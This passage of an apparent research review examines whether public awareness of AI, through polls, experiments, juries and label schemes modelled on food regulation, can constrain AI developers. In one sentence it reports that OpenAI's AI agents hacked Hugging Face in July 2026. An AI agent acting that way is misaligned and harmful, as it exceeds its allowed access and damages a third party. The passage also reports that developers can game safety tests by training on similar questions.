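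It is harder to tell what people would give up for a slowdown. The question about safety standards mentions a drawback, but one that most obviously affects the companies. Some supporters might change their minds if the rules made their subscription more expensive or delayed a tool they wanted. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 69% thought it was important to stay ahead of China, and Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) notes that it is unclear how people would rank this against safety. AP-NORC's figures suggest that people care more about safety, although nobody had to choose between the two. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, whereas slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

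People may also act differently from how they answer surveys. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah who is frustrated by the lack of regulation and deeply concerned about AI's effects on children. She would count as a critic in a poll, but she regularly uses AI to create assignments, so she also counts as a user in an AI company's business figures. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota who fears losing his job to self-driving trucks, told them, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." People who feel that way could want a company to change and still do nothing about it.

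A dramatic safety incident doesn't always shift opinion much, either. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A Quinnipiac poll in September found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. Over the same six months, the share who opposed building a data centre in their own community rose from 65% to 72%.

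### Opinions formed on the spot

Some people have no settled view of AI policy and come up with an answer when a pollster asks. Three polls from September 2026 suggest that this is common when people are asked which party would handle AI better. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll. Two weeks later, a Quinnipiac University poll found Democrats ahead by 42% to 29%. An AP-NORC poll taken at almost the same time found the parties nearly level, at 23% and 21%, with 39% of respondents trusting neither.

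The polls disagree partly because they surveyed different groups and offered different answers. Quinnipiac and the Times polled voters, while AP-NORC polled all adults. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference between the parties" only when voters volunteered that answer, and 13% did. Still, firmly held views should not depend this much on which answers a poll offers.

Quinnipiac also found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. That preference threatens AI companies less if voters cannot tell which candidates would put those guardrails in place.

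### How AI ranked among voters' concerns

AI was a middling issue for voters in the November 2026 midterm elections. In October, AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults which issues were among the most important to their vote. EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reports that 85% named the economy, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care, 64% the war with Iran and 35% AI.

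Because people could name several issues, 35% probably overstates how much weight they give AI. *Factbox-Nine things on US voters' minds ahead of midterm elections* (Lange, 2026) reports registered voters' answers from a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,765 adults taken in the last days before the election. Asked for their top issue, 48% chose the cost of living, 26% democratic norms and 13% immigration, leaving about 13% for all other issues combined. Yet 42% of the same voters called limiting the construction of AI data centres very important or the most important issue. Many people will call an issue very important when a pollster asks about it but vote on something else.

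Data centres may matter to voters for reasons that have little to do with how AI works. In an October Gallup poll, 30% of registered voters rated data centre construction as extremely important to their vote, according to EconoTimes. Tamilla Triantoro, a business professor at Quinnipiac, argued that AI has to win the public's acceptance once it has "a physical address". Claims Journal attributes much of the backlash to rising electricity prices, which people blame on data centres. If enough voters oppose data centres because of their electricity bills, they could slow the training of stronger models by limiting the supply of computing power, even if they know nothing about the models.

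## Experiments that inform citizens, legislators and jurors

Experiments can test whether learning about AI changes what people want, because researchers choose at random who receives a lesson, a warning or a briefing. If enough people take part, those who receive the information and those who don't start out much the same, so a clear difference between them afterwards probably comes from the information.

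### Warnings, lessons and labels

A short warning can make a chatbot less persuasive. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), 3,208 Americans discussed a political topic with an AI model instructed to change their minds. Some first read a warning that such models can have motives beyond accuracy and may emphasise one side of an issue. Opinions moved about 8 points towards the model's side on a 100-point scale without the warning, and roughly half as far with it. Telling people which side the model would take made no detectable further difference.

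When Orchinik and Rand pooled their results in points, the warning reduced the shift by about two out of 100, which looks smaller than the percentage reduction. The warning had no significant effect on trust in generative AI as a whole. An AI company would have little to fear from a warning like this, since people resisted the argument without turning against the product.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested a longer lesson on 274 Americans. One group played a game as a language model in training. They predicted the next word, copied example answers and chose the replies that a scoring system would rate highest. A control group watched a video on the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to extract money for no stated reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

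The game reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. If half the control group had been persuaded, about 37% of the players would have been. But the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. Among people who gave money, players gave more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63 on average) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61). Players may have become more discerning, but the groups compared were small. Fan and colleagues also relied on participants' own ratings of their AI literacy, the kind of measure that Tully and colleagues criticised.

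Both teams measured persuasion in the same session as the warning or lesson, so we don't know whether the protection would last until an election.

A warning can also lower people's trust in AI without helping them decide when to rely on it. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) reports an experiment on health information in which risk notices reduced trust in AI models by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. On average, people became no more confident about when to rely on a model. Those who scored well on a test of AI knowledge did gain confidence, while those who scored poorly mostly trusted the models less. People may need some background knowledge before a warning is much use to them.

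Labels did little to protect people from a chatbot that was selling something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored" and promoted them in five ways.

| How participants met the sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming the promoted books |
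|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first, in neutral language | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, plus a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

With the labels and warning, participants chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Participants could also swap their book for $1. After the researchers revealed which books they had promoted, the share who kept their book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had used a persuasive chatbot.

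The reason a warning worked so much better against political persuasion is unclear. People may defend a political opinion they already hold but not mind a sponsored book if it sounds good. Whatever the reason, a company selling sponsored recommendations could probably accept a labelling rule like this one without losing much revenue.

### What people want after they learn more

Facts about AI can change people's beliefs a lot but barely change what they want done about it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) showed 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's environmental benefits, a short text about its energy use, or no text. They measured beliefs and policy views on scales from -100 to 100. The text about energy use made people's view of AI's environmental impact 29 points more negative, but raised support for stricter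 environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5 points.

The same text made people say they would use AI less, but it had no clear effect on whether they intended to pay for a premium chatbot. The positive text increased their intention to pay. If people act on these intentions, a company could gain more from good publicity than it loses from bad, but Brodeur and colleagues did not measure actual purchases.

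Political arguments about AI have a similar effect on policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, ran an experiment in late 2024 with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Some read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced version of an invented politician's statement about AI and automation. The pessimistic version raised the share who wanted politicians to intervene by 6.7 percentage points, from 64%. The balanced one raised it by 4 points, and the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6.

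These statements contained promises and predictions as well as facts, so their effects can't be attributed to understanding alone. Understanding did have plenty of room to improve, though. Battiston and colleagues asked whether chatbots work by prediction, by fixed rules or by replicating the human brain. In the control group, 24% correctly chose prediction, fewer than the third expected from random guessing.

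*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises experiments by Hoes and Gilardi in which people who read about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about the harms AI is already causing. These results are evidence against some researchers' worry that talk of human extinction distracts people from current harms. Politicians and funders could still be distracted even if individual readers are not.

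A live event can also raise concern, but the evidence is weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk by Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues that advanced AI could kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from 50% to 70%. The biggest changes were among people who had heard little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

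The study had no control group, and people chose to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They may also have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, who co-wrote the study. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, so agreement could rise by at most seven percentage points.

Deliberative polls give people more time and a wider range of arguments. Organisers survey a representative group, let its members study and discuss an issue, and survey them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) notes that participants often become measurably better informed and that average opinion can change substantially. The process can also bring opposing sides closer together on complex policies.

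Meta sponsored a deliberative poll on chatbots in 2023, which Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran with 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. The poll was unusual in presenting informed public opinion directly to a frontier developer. But Meta chose the subject and remained free to ignore the answers, so participants could express their views but the poll gave them no power to penalize the company.

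### Information persuades better than it mobilises

People can change their minds about an issue without doing anything about it. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The two studies had 14,779 participants. In the second, talking with the model raised the share of people who signed by about 20 percentage points compared with a chat on a neutral topic.

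The researchers tried eight persuasion strategies in that study. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change their attitudes but the least effective way to get signatures, although it still raised signing by 16 points. Conversations that people said taught them the most were no better at producing signatures, and the strategies that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce more action. With only eight strategies to compare, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate link between attitude change and action.

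The conversations changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the petition, and increased signing mainly among people who already supported it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% of Americans already supported independent safety standards for AI. If petitions about AI work the same way, campaigners might gain more by giving these supporters something specific to do than by teaching them more about the technology.

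People who say they are willing to act often don't follow through. Almost 43% of the participants in Battiston and colleagues' experiment said they would sign a petition about AI and automation, but only about 3% of the sample signed on the website. Reading either the optimistic or the balanced statement reduced willingness to sign by about three points. A balanced account of the arguments could therefore increase demand for regulation while leaving fewer people prepared to campaign for it.

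Signing rates vary widely between studies. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology founder, describes a randomised trial that Social Change Lab ran with 3,467 British adults in March 2026. After reading about harms from AI, over a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. The reading may partly explain the difference, and the trial also took place more than a year later.

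Researchers also disagree about which harms prompt action. In the Social Change Lab trial, environmental harm scored 100 on an index of willingness to act, job losses 58 and human extinction 14. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that jobs and harm to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Extinction came last in both studies. Trippenbach and colleagues are not neutral, since they work for organisations that campaign or advise on AI policy and they argue for raising public pressure through everyday concerns. If they are right, though, the public will push hardest on issues such as children's chatbots and data centres, and least on the training of models that could cause a catastrophe.

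### Telling legislators what AI does and what voters want

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes a late 2021 experiment in which the researchers worked with a think tank to email roughly 7,300 US state legislators about AI. Some legislators received expert information with a fact sheet, and others received a story, such as the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after a facial recognition error. A control group received only background on the think tank. Every email included an invitation to a webinar.

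*Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting* reports that, compared with the control email, emails containing expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28% and emails containing stories increased it by 34%. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories worked better. Legislators paid as much attention to ethical concerns as to economic competition. Those in states without AI laws responded more, as did those in better-resourced legislatures.

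"Engagement" here meant clicking on a link, or registering for or attending the webinar. A legislator's office can click on a fact sheet without it changing the legislator's vote. The experiment also took place before ChatGPT existed, when an email about AI was more of a novelty. Researchers have tried similar emails on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials with policymakers who were already interested in substance use. That work also concerns getting lawmakers' attention, which is several steps away from passing a law.

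Telling legislators what their constituents think can change how they vote. Before a special session of New Mexico's legislature in 2008, the political scientists Daniel Butler and David Nickerson asked 10,690 residents what they thought of the governor's spending plans. They sent a random half of the state's legislators the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote in line with local opinion.

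Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, pointed out that legislators might have shared the results with colleagues in the control group. Comparing the two groups would then miss part of the effect, so Coppock reanalysed the experiment to allow for sharing. The concern is reasonable because legislators often rely on one another for information. Zelizer (2018), in *Legislating while Learning*, used field experiments to study cues from colleagues alongside staff briefings and group discussions. One well-informed legislator could therefore influence several others, much as one expert watchdog can monitor on behalf of many voters.

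The New Mexico experiment suggests that some unpopular votes are honest mistakes. Congressional offices make similar mistakes, according to *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019) by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes. They surveyed senior staff in Congress and compared the staff's guesses about constituents' opinions with estimates from polls. The guesses were systematically wrong, and more so among staff who relied more on business and conservative groups for policy information.

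If an office hears about AI mainly from the industry, it could likewise underestimate how many of its voters want stricter rules. Correcting that mistake would be much cheaper than educating the voters. But a member of Congress can know that a rule is popular and still oppose it, for example because few people will change their vote over AI. The New Mexico survey also covered specific proposals just before legislators voted on them, whereas many AI polls cover general principles.

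### Helping jurors follow the evidence

Jurors in a case against an AI company may have to decide why a chatbot gave a harmful answer and whether its maker could have prevented it. Researchers test how well jurors handle technical evidence by showing mock jurors a staged trial. In *Science in the Jury Box* (2011), Valerie Hans and colleagues showed 480 people from a Delaware jury pool a videotaped robbery trial with mitochondrial DNA evidence. Most understood the evidence fairly well, though some made errors. People with more education, and especially those who had taken more maths and science courses, understood it better.

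The same research project found that, of the several aids it tested, checklists guiding jurors through the DNA evidence and notebooks with the experts' slides and a glossary modestly improved understanding. Nelson Recruiting's *How Mock Jury Research Reveals Whether Jurors Understand Complex Technical Evidence* notes that a juror who understands the science can explain it to the rest during discussion. A jury may therefore need only one or two people who follow the evidence, provided the others listen to them.

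Better understanding can change what jurors decide. In a 1994 experiment by Lynne ForsterLee, Irwin Horowitz and Martin Bourgeois, mock jurors heard a complex injury case with several plaintiffs, some of whom deserved more compensation than others. Jurors who took notes remembered more of the relevant evidence and distinguished better between the plaintiffs. So better understanding made awards more accurate, which doesn't necessarily mean larger awards against the company.

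Information about AI can even reduce liability. In a 2025 study, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked 1,334 American adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a cancer. More people sided with the patient if an AI system had caught the problem than if the AI had also missed it. Telling participants how often the AI was wrong made them more lenient towards the radiologist. The defendant was a doctor, so the study doesn't show how people would judge the company that built the AI.

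Most work on AI and juries concerns AI as evidence or as a courtroom tool, rather than the liability of AI companies. *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* (2026) argues for new jury instructions to stop people from dismissing genuine evidence as a deepfake. Thomson Reuters reports a panel's view that AI-generated evidence, such as an accident reconstruction, can help jurors understand expert testimony if the methods are transparent. Gikay and Guilfoyne used mock trials to evaluate an AI system that finds and presents evidence on command, in *Report on Findings from a Comparison of AI-Assisted and Conventional Jury Trials*. This work doesn't show whether a juror who understands AI would be harder on OpenAI or Google.

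People who understand AI may be kept off juries. In American courts, lawyers can ask the judge to remove potential jurors who may be biased. They can also remove a few without giving a reason, usually three per side in federal civil cases. A machine learning engineer might have useful knowledge but also have a friend at the company or a firm opinion about it. A lawyer may also worry that the other jurors will defer to the engineer.

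If one person in ten in the jury pool understood AI well, a randomly drawn jury of eight would include at least one of them 57% of the time. But if the court calls 14 people and one side uses its three challenges on those who know most, that side can remove everyone who understands AI well about 96% of the time. If four people in ten understood AI well, the same tactic would succeed only about 12% of the time. Wider public education could therefore help juries in a way that a small number of experts cannot, because lawyers would run out of challenges.

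### Why experiments stop short of the company

These experiments mostly test the first three steps of the causal chain: learning, wanting and acting. Petitions, donations and book choices are real actions, but none of the experiments measured whether an AI company lost money or changed a decision. The New Mexico experiment did change decisions with consequences, but the people making them were legislators who were about to vote and would have to answer to their constituents.

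It is hard to run a convincing experiment on frontier developers because there are so few of them. Suppose researchers chose two of five developers at random and ran a public information campaign about each, and only those two then delayed a model. There are ten possible pairs, so even if the campaigns had no effect, the researchers would have had a one in ten chance of choosing the two companies that were going to delay anyway. The companies also watch one another, so a campaign about one could change what its rivals do.

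Researchers could learn more from a single company by randomly varying the complaints it receives, but this would mostly test small decisions, such as how quickly it fixes a fault. The food industry is easier to study because one labelling rule can affect hundreds of companies and thousands of products at once.

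## Nutrition labels and what food companies changed

A food label can improve diets in two ways. Shoppers can read it and buy something else, or the producer can change the recipe, which researchers call reformulation. Reformulation is the closer parallel to constraining an AI company, and it also affects people who never read the label.

*A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues, 2019) pooled 60 studies from 11 countries. It covered labels on packages, menus and supermarket shelves.

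| What changed | Average change | 95% confidence interval | Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calories people consumed | −6.6% | −8.8% to −4.4% | 31 |
| Total fat people consumed | −10.6% | −17.7% to −3.5% | 13 |
| Other unhealthy options people consumed | −13.0% | −25.7% to −0.2% | 16 |
| Vegetables people consumed | +13.5% | +2.4% to +24.6% | 5 |
| Sodium in products | −8.9% | −17.3% to −0.6% | 4 |
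| Artificial trans fat in products | −64.3% | −91.1% to −37.5% | 3 |

Producers cut the trans fat in their products far more than shoppers cut their intake of anything, but the trans fat estimate comes from only three studies. The sodium estimate comes from four studies, and a true effect close to zero would also fit their data.

Labels had no detectable effect on people's intake of fruit, whole grains or saturated fat, according to Tufts Now's *Front and center* (2018), a university summary of the research. Producers did not detectably change the calories, sugar, saturated fat or fibre in their products, though few studies looked at this. Dariush Mozaffarian, the senior researcher, pointed out that sodium and trans fat are both additives, which companies may find easier to change than what a food naturally contains. Many of the studies were not randomised, so other pressures on the companies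 could explain some of the changes.

Shangguan and colleagues found no consistent difference between types of label, but later reviews did. A systematic review of 221 articles on front-of-pack labels concluded, with moderate certainty, that labels that interpret the numbers for shoppers improve choices more than labels that only list them. *Impact of color-coded and warning nutrition labelling schemes* estimated that nutrient warnings multiply the odds of choosing a healthier product by 3.6, compared with 1.5 for traffic-light colours. If half of shoppers would have chosen the healthier product anyway, 78% would choose it with a warning and 60% with traffic-light colours.

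### How trans fat left American food

Artificial trans fat became common partly because of earlier health advice. *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology* describes how, between the 1960s and the 1980s, food companies replaced animal fats and tropical oils with partially hydrogenated oil, which is vegetable oil treated with hydrogen to make it more solid. In a trial reported in 1990, 59 healthy people spent three weeks on each of three diets that differed in type of fat. Compared with oleic acid, the main fat in olive oil, trans fat raised LDL ("bad") cholesterol and lowered HDL ("good") cholesterol.

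The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) left trans fat off the nutrition labels it finalised in 1993. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, petitioned the agency in 1994, arguing that the labels understated how much heart-damaging fat a food contained (FDA, 2003). The agency did not issue a rule requiring companies to list trans fat until July 2003, and the rule came into force in 2006.

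By then, companies also faced pressure from lawsuits and from state and local governments. In May 2003 the lawyer Stephen Joseph sued Kraft over the trans fat in Oreos. He dropped the case within weeks, after Kraft said it was working to reduce the trans fat. In 2005 McDonald's agreed to pay $8.5 million to settle claims that it had not properly told customers about delays in changing its cooking oil. State and local governments began proposing restrictions in 2003, according to the European Commission (2019), and New York City later restricted trans fat in restaurants. *Trans Fatty Acid Intakes and Food Sources in the U.S. Population* reports that one state enacted a limit in 2009, while legislators in 13 others proposed one.

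Food companies then changed their products quickly. *Potential of trans fats policies to reduce socioeconomic inequalities in mortality* cites a market analysis in which two-thirds of processed foods contained less trans fat in 2011 than in 2007. Average trans fat content fell by 49%, most steeply in the first year. NACS, the convenience store trade association, reported an FDA estimate that Americans' trans fat intake fell by about 78% between 2003 and 2012.

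But companies could print "zero" if a serving contained less than half a gram of trans fat. Someone who ate six servings with 0.4 grams each would get 2.4 grams from packets marked "zero". The World Health Organization recommends limiting trans fat to 1% of calories, or about 2.2 grams on a 2,000-calorie diet.

The FDA eventually ordered companies to stop using partially hydrogenated oils in food instead of relying on shoppers to avoid them. Responding partly to petitions, FDA (2015) determined that experts no longer agreed that the oils were safe, and gave companies until June 2018 to comply. At the time of the order, the Environmental Working Group, a campaign organisation, reported in *FDA Orders 3-Year Phase Out Artificial Trans Fat Source* that 27% of more than 84,000 processed foods still contained artificial trans fat ingredients.

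Nobody has isolated the effect of the labels alone. *Systematic review of dietary trans-fat reduction interventions* found no empirical studies of trans fat labels by themselves, only five modelling studies. The 64% fall in the pooled research therefore probably partly reflects lawsuits, local bans and new science.

Europe's experience suggests that companies can reformulate without a compulsory label. Dutch and other European companies began voluntarily reducing trans fat in margarine as early as 1995, according to *Molecular Approaches Reduce Saturates and Eliminate trans Fats in Food Oils*. Between 1990 and 2010, people in Western Europe got about 1.1% of their calories from trans fat, compared with 2.9% in North America. Denmark went straight to a legal limit in 2003, according to *Global Surveillance of trans-Fatty Acids*.

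The American label probably still sped up the move away from trans fats. Packaged foods changed fastest soon after it came into force, and New York's restaurant rules did not apply to them. But restaurants and food manufacturers often need the same new oils, so restricting trans fats in restaurants could make it cheaper for manufacturers to switch. In Food Safety News' *Big Drop in US Trans Fat Levels* (2012), Michael Jacobson of the Center for Science in the Public Interest credited the labels and the farmers, seed developers and oil processors who produced the alternatives.

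Researchers found the harm, and a small group of specialists petitioned the regulator, much like the informed watchers in theories of political oversight. This didn't require most Americans to understand fat chemistry. The process was also slow, with 28 years between the 1990 trial and the FDA's deadline.

### What Chile's warning labels changed

In June 2016 Chile began requiring warnings on the front of packaged foods that exceeded limits for sugar, calories, sodium or saturated fat. The first limits for solid foods included 22.5 grams of sugar and 350 calories per 100 grams. Stricter limits followed in 2018 and 2019, on a schedule the government had announced at the start.

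Barahona, Otero and Otero (2023), in *Equilibrium Effects of Food Labeling Policies*, studied the law's effect on breakfast cereal. They followed purchases by 524,000 regular Walmart customers from May 2015 to March 2018 and compared sales of labelled and unlabelled cereals before and after the law. They also compared the cereals' nutrition tables from 2016 and 2018. They surveyed 1,500 people in Argentina, which did not yet have the labels, to find out what shoppers believed without them.

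Sales of cereals with warning labels fell by 26% relative to those without, mainly because the labels told people something they didn't know. Sales of cereals that people had wrongly thought were low in calories fell by about 40% and stayed down. Cereals that people already thought were high in calories lost some sales at first but recovered within about six months.

These percentages exaggerate how many people switched, because each switch lowers sales of a labelled cereal and raises sales of an unlabelled one. Even so, the 26% fall means the ratio of unlabelled to labelled sales rose by a factor of only about 1.4. This is well below the warning-label review's estimate of 3.6, though the two figures measure slightly different things.

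Producers responded by changing recipes, often by just enough to avoid a warning, which economists call bunching. Of the 55 cereals above the calorie limit in 2016, 13 had dropped below it by 2018, and eight of those sat right at the limit. Nine of the 27 cereals above the sugar limit dropped below it, six of them to between 20 and 22.5 grams. Across all the cereals, weighted by their earlier sales, sugar content fell by 11.5% and calories by 2.8%.

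A fixed limit gives companies more reason to change products just above it than products far above it. A company can remove the warning from a cereal with 24 grams of sugar by cutting less than two grams. For a cereal with 40 grams, it would have to cut nearly half the sugar, and cutting a quarter would leave the warning in place. Companies may therefore change their most sugary products the least.

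Barahona and colleagues built a model of the cereal market to separate the effect of shoppers from that of producers. They estimated that the labels' annual benefit to the average customer, counting health, taste and price, was 27 cents when only shoppers could respond, 25 cents when companies could also change prices, and 46 cents when companies could change both prices and recipes. New recipes accounted for a little under half of the 46 cents. The amounts are small partly because the average customer spent only about $25 a year on cereal.

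The labels delivered 8% of the benefit that the model predicts if shoppers knew exactly what every cereal contained. Bunching partly explains the shortfall. As more cereals ended up just under the limit, the average sugar content of unlabelled cereals rose, so shoppers could learn less from the absence of a warning. Interviews in Chile suggested that shoppers hadn't noticed this change.

A stricter limit can still be worth having because it gives producers more reason to change, even though it is less informative to shoppers. In a sugar-only version of the model, the best limit for informing shoppers is 16.5 grams. When producers' responses are also included, the best limit is 8.5 grams, and the benefit to shoppers is 20% higher.

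*Food Labeling Policies* (Barahona, Otero and colleagues, 2025) extended the research to other foods. Sugar per dollar spent fell by 9% and calories by 6%. Shoppers switched to healthier versions of the same food but showed no sign of replacing cereal with eggs or fruit. Labels had little effect on soft drinks, probably because people already knew which ones contained sugar.

Nearly all the yogurts above the sugar limit dropped below it, while only about 5% of the labelled cookies changed. Yogurt makers can replace sugar with cheap sweeteners, but sugar also gives a cookie its bulk, and without it the cookie may crumble. When the limits tightened, many drinks and yogurts moved again, to just below the new limits.

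Besides requiring labels, the law banned schools from selling labelled products and companies from advertising them to children under 14. Because it applied nationwide, researchers had no unaffected part of Chile to use as a comparison. But the bunching is hard to explain without the limits, since few companies would otherwise happen to choose 350 calories.

### When labels fail or backfire

Some labels have made food less healthy. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 gave the United States its standard nutrition panel. Christine Moorman, Rosellina Ferraro and Joel Huber found that brands covered by the law became less nutritious relative to products it didn't cover, while their taste improved. This is possibly because most shoppers cared more about taste than about the numbers on the panel, so companies competed on taste. Other researchers' comments on the finding appear with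 a response in *Commentaries and Reply to "Unintended Nutrition Consequences"* (Moorman, Ferraro and Huber, 2012).

The same law may have strengthened the largest companies. INFORMS's *Study Finds New Nutrition Labels Inadvertently Hurt Competition in Food Industry* (2005) describes Duke University research that found a higher percentage of companies with small market shares left food categories after the labels were introduced in 1994. If AI labels required expensive testing, they could similarly favor OpenAI and Google over new rivals.

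Restaurant labels have a weak record too. *A Meta-Analysis to Determine the Impact of Restaurant Menu Labeling on Calories* found no change in the fat, saturated fat, carbohydrate or sodium that people ordered. Only three or four studies measured each nutrient, and some of the menus showed only calories, so diners could hardly use them to avoid salt. New York City required chain restaurants to put a warning icon next to very salty dishes, but about a year later the restaurants offered no fewer of those dishes, according to *Changes in consumer purchasing patterns at New York City chain restaurants*.

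Companies can also replace one harmful ingredient with another. Trans fat itself had replaced animal fat. One way to remove trans fat is to hydrogenate an oil completely, which makes it fully saturated, and then blend it with untreated oil, but this can add saturated fat. In Chile, cereal makers replaced sugar with sweeteners such as maltitol and sucralose, which count as harmless in the cereal model. The later Chilean research, however, found that reformulated products tended to improve on several nutrients at once, with little sign that they got worse on others.

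A label that reports only a few measures can leave out others that matter. The FDA has proposed a box on the front of packages showing saturated fat, sodium and added sugar, partly to push companies to reformulate their products. *What is the Likely Impact of the Proposed Food and Drug Administration Front-of-Package Criteria on the Labeling of Foods?* calls these three measures "relatively crude", because the health effects of saturated fat depend partly on the food that contains it.

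### What an AI safety label would need

Food labels changed products most when a laboratory could measure the ingredient, a small change could remove the warning, buyers benefited personally from the healthier version, and producers had a cheap substitute. Judging by Chile's results, the label should also give buyers new information. The warning "AI can make mistakes" probably isn't new information to anyone who has used a chatbot for a week.

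The table applies some of these conditions to four possible warnings. The ratings are rough judgements.

| Possible warning on an AI model | Can outsiders measure it? | Does the buyer benefit from a safer version? | Is there a cheap fix? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often states false facts | Fairly well, for set topics | Yes | Partly |
| Often agrees with users who are wrong | Fairly well | Yes, though some users enjoy it | Probably |
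| Could help someone build a weapon | Only with specialist tests | Hardly at all | Partly, but filters also block legitimate research |
| Its maker is developing a stronger model too fast | No agreed measure | Hardly at all | No |

Even in the first two rows, measurement is harder for AI than for food. A company can raise a model's safety score by training it on questions like those in the test, without making it much safer elsewhere, whereas a cereal maker can lower a sugar reading only by removing sugar. Independent testers would need to keep their questions secret and change them regularly. They would also need access to the model, which requires more of a company than letting it fill in its own label, as app makers do with privacy labels.

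AI law already has at least one numerical threshold. The EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ basic calculations. Regulators can count calculations, at least roughly, but the count measures how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous it is. Developers could also bunch just below the limit, without much benefit to anyone, by training their models slightly less and letting them use more computing power on each answer.

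Existing proposals for AI labels look more like the nutrition panel on the back of a packet than like Chile's warnings. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents describing what a model is for and how well it performs in different conditions and for different groups of people. In 2024 Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, announced plans to ask developers, through guidelines, to tell users about their data, test results and remaining risks. She compared this to the labels on medicines and household appliances.

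Both proposals would give journalists and specialists something to check. But neither sets a limit that a company could stay below by making its product safer, so a developer would have little reason to change its product as Chile's yogurt makers did. A stronger version would put a prominent warning on any chatbot that encouraged delusions more often than a fixed rate in an independent test. Parents and employers would have a personal reason to avoid a chatbot with that warning, and the developer could probably retrain the model without delaying its next release.

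A warning that an AI model could help someone build weapons would be more like a warning on cookies. Sugar both sweetens a cookie and holds it together. The knowledge of biology that makes a model dangerous also makes it useful to medical researchers, so a company cannot easily remove the danger without making the model less useful. Most customers would also gain almost nothing personally from the safer model.

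In the cereal research's model, labels did better than taxes when the main problem was that shoppers were misinformed. Taxes did better when the harm fell on other people or when shoppers lacked self-control, because a tax makes the harmful product more expensive whatever the buyer believes. This suggests that if an AI model mainly endangers strangers, a charge, a liability rule or a legal limit would work better than a label, because it would give the model's maker a reason to change that doesn't depend on customers reading a label.

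## Privacy awareness and what technology companies changed

Shoppers in Chile changed what they bought when they learned something new from a label. Privacy campaigners face a harder problem, because people who already say they care about their data often hand it over for very little. Researchers call this the privacy paradox. If people do this because they don't really care, companies can safely ignore polls about privacy, and perhaps about AI too.

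### Friends' email addresses for a pizza

In 2014 a student project gave MIT undergraduates $100 each in bitcoin. Athey, Catalini and colleagues used the giveaway to run a field experiment on thousands of students (*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, 2026). They asked students for their friends' email addresses and offered some students a pizza to share with those friends. Students could protect their friends' privacy by entering invalid addresses, but the offer of pizza sharply reduced the share who did.

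The students also had to pick a digital wallet for the bitcoin. The researchers listed the wallets in random order, and the order affected students' choices, often against their stated privacy preferences. Giving students more information about the privacy trade-offs did not help.

MIT students know more about technology than most people, so general ignorance of computers probably doesn't explain why they shared friends' email addresses for pizza. But an email address is not very sensitive, and any harm from sharing it would fall on the friend, not the student. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about how people treat their own medical records.

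### Uncertainty and resignation

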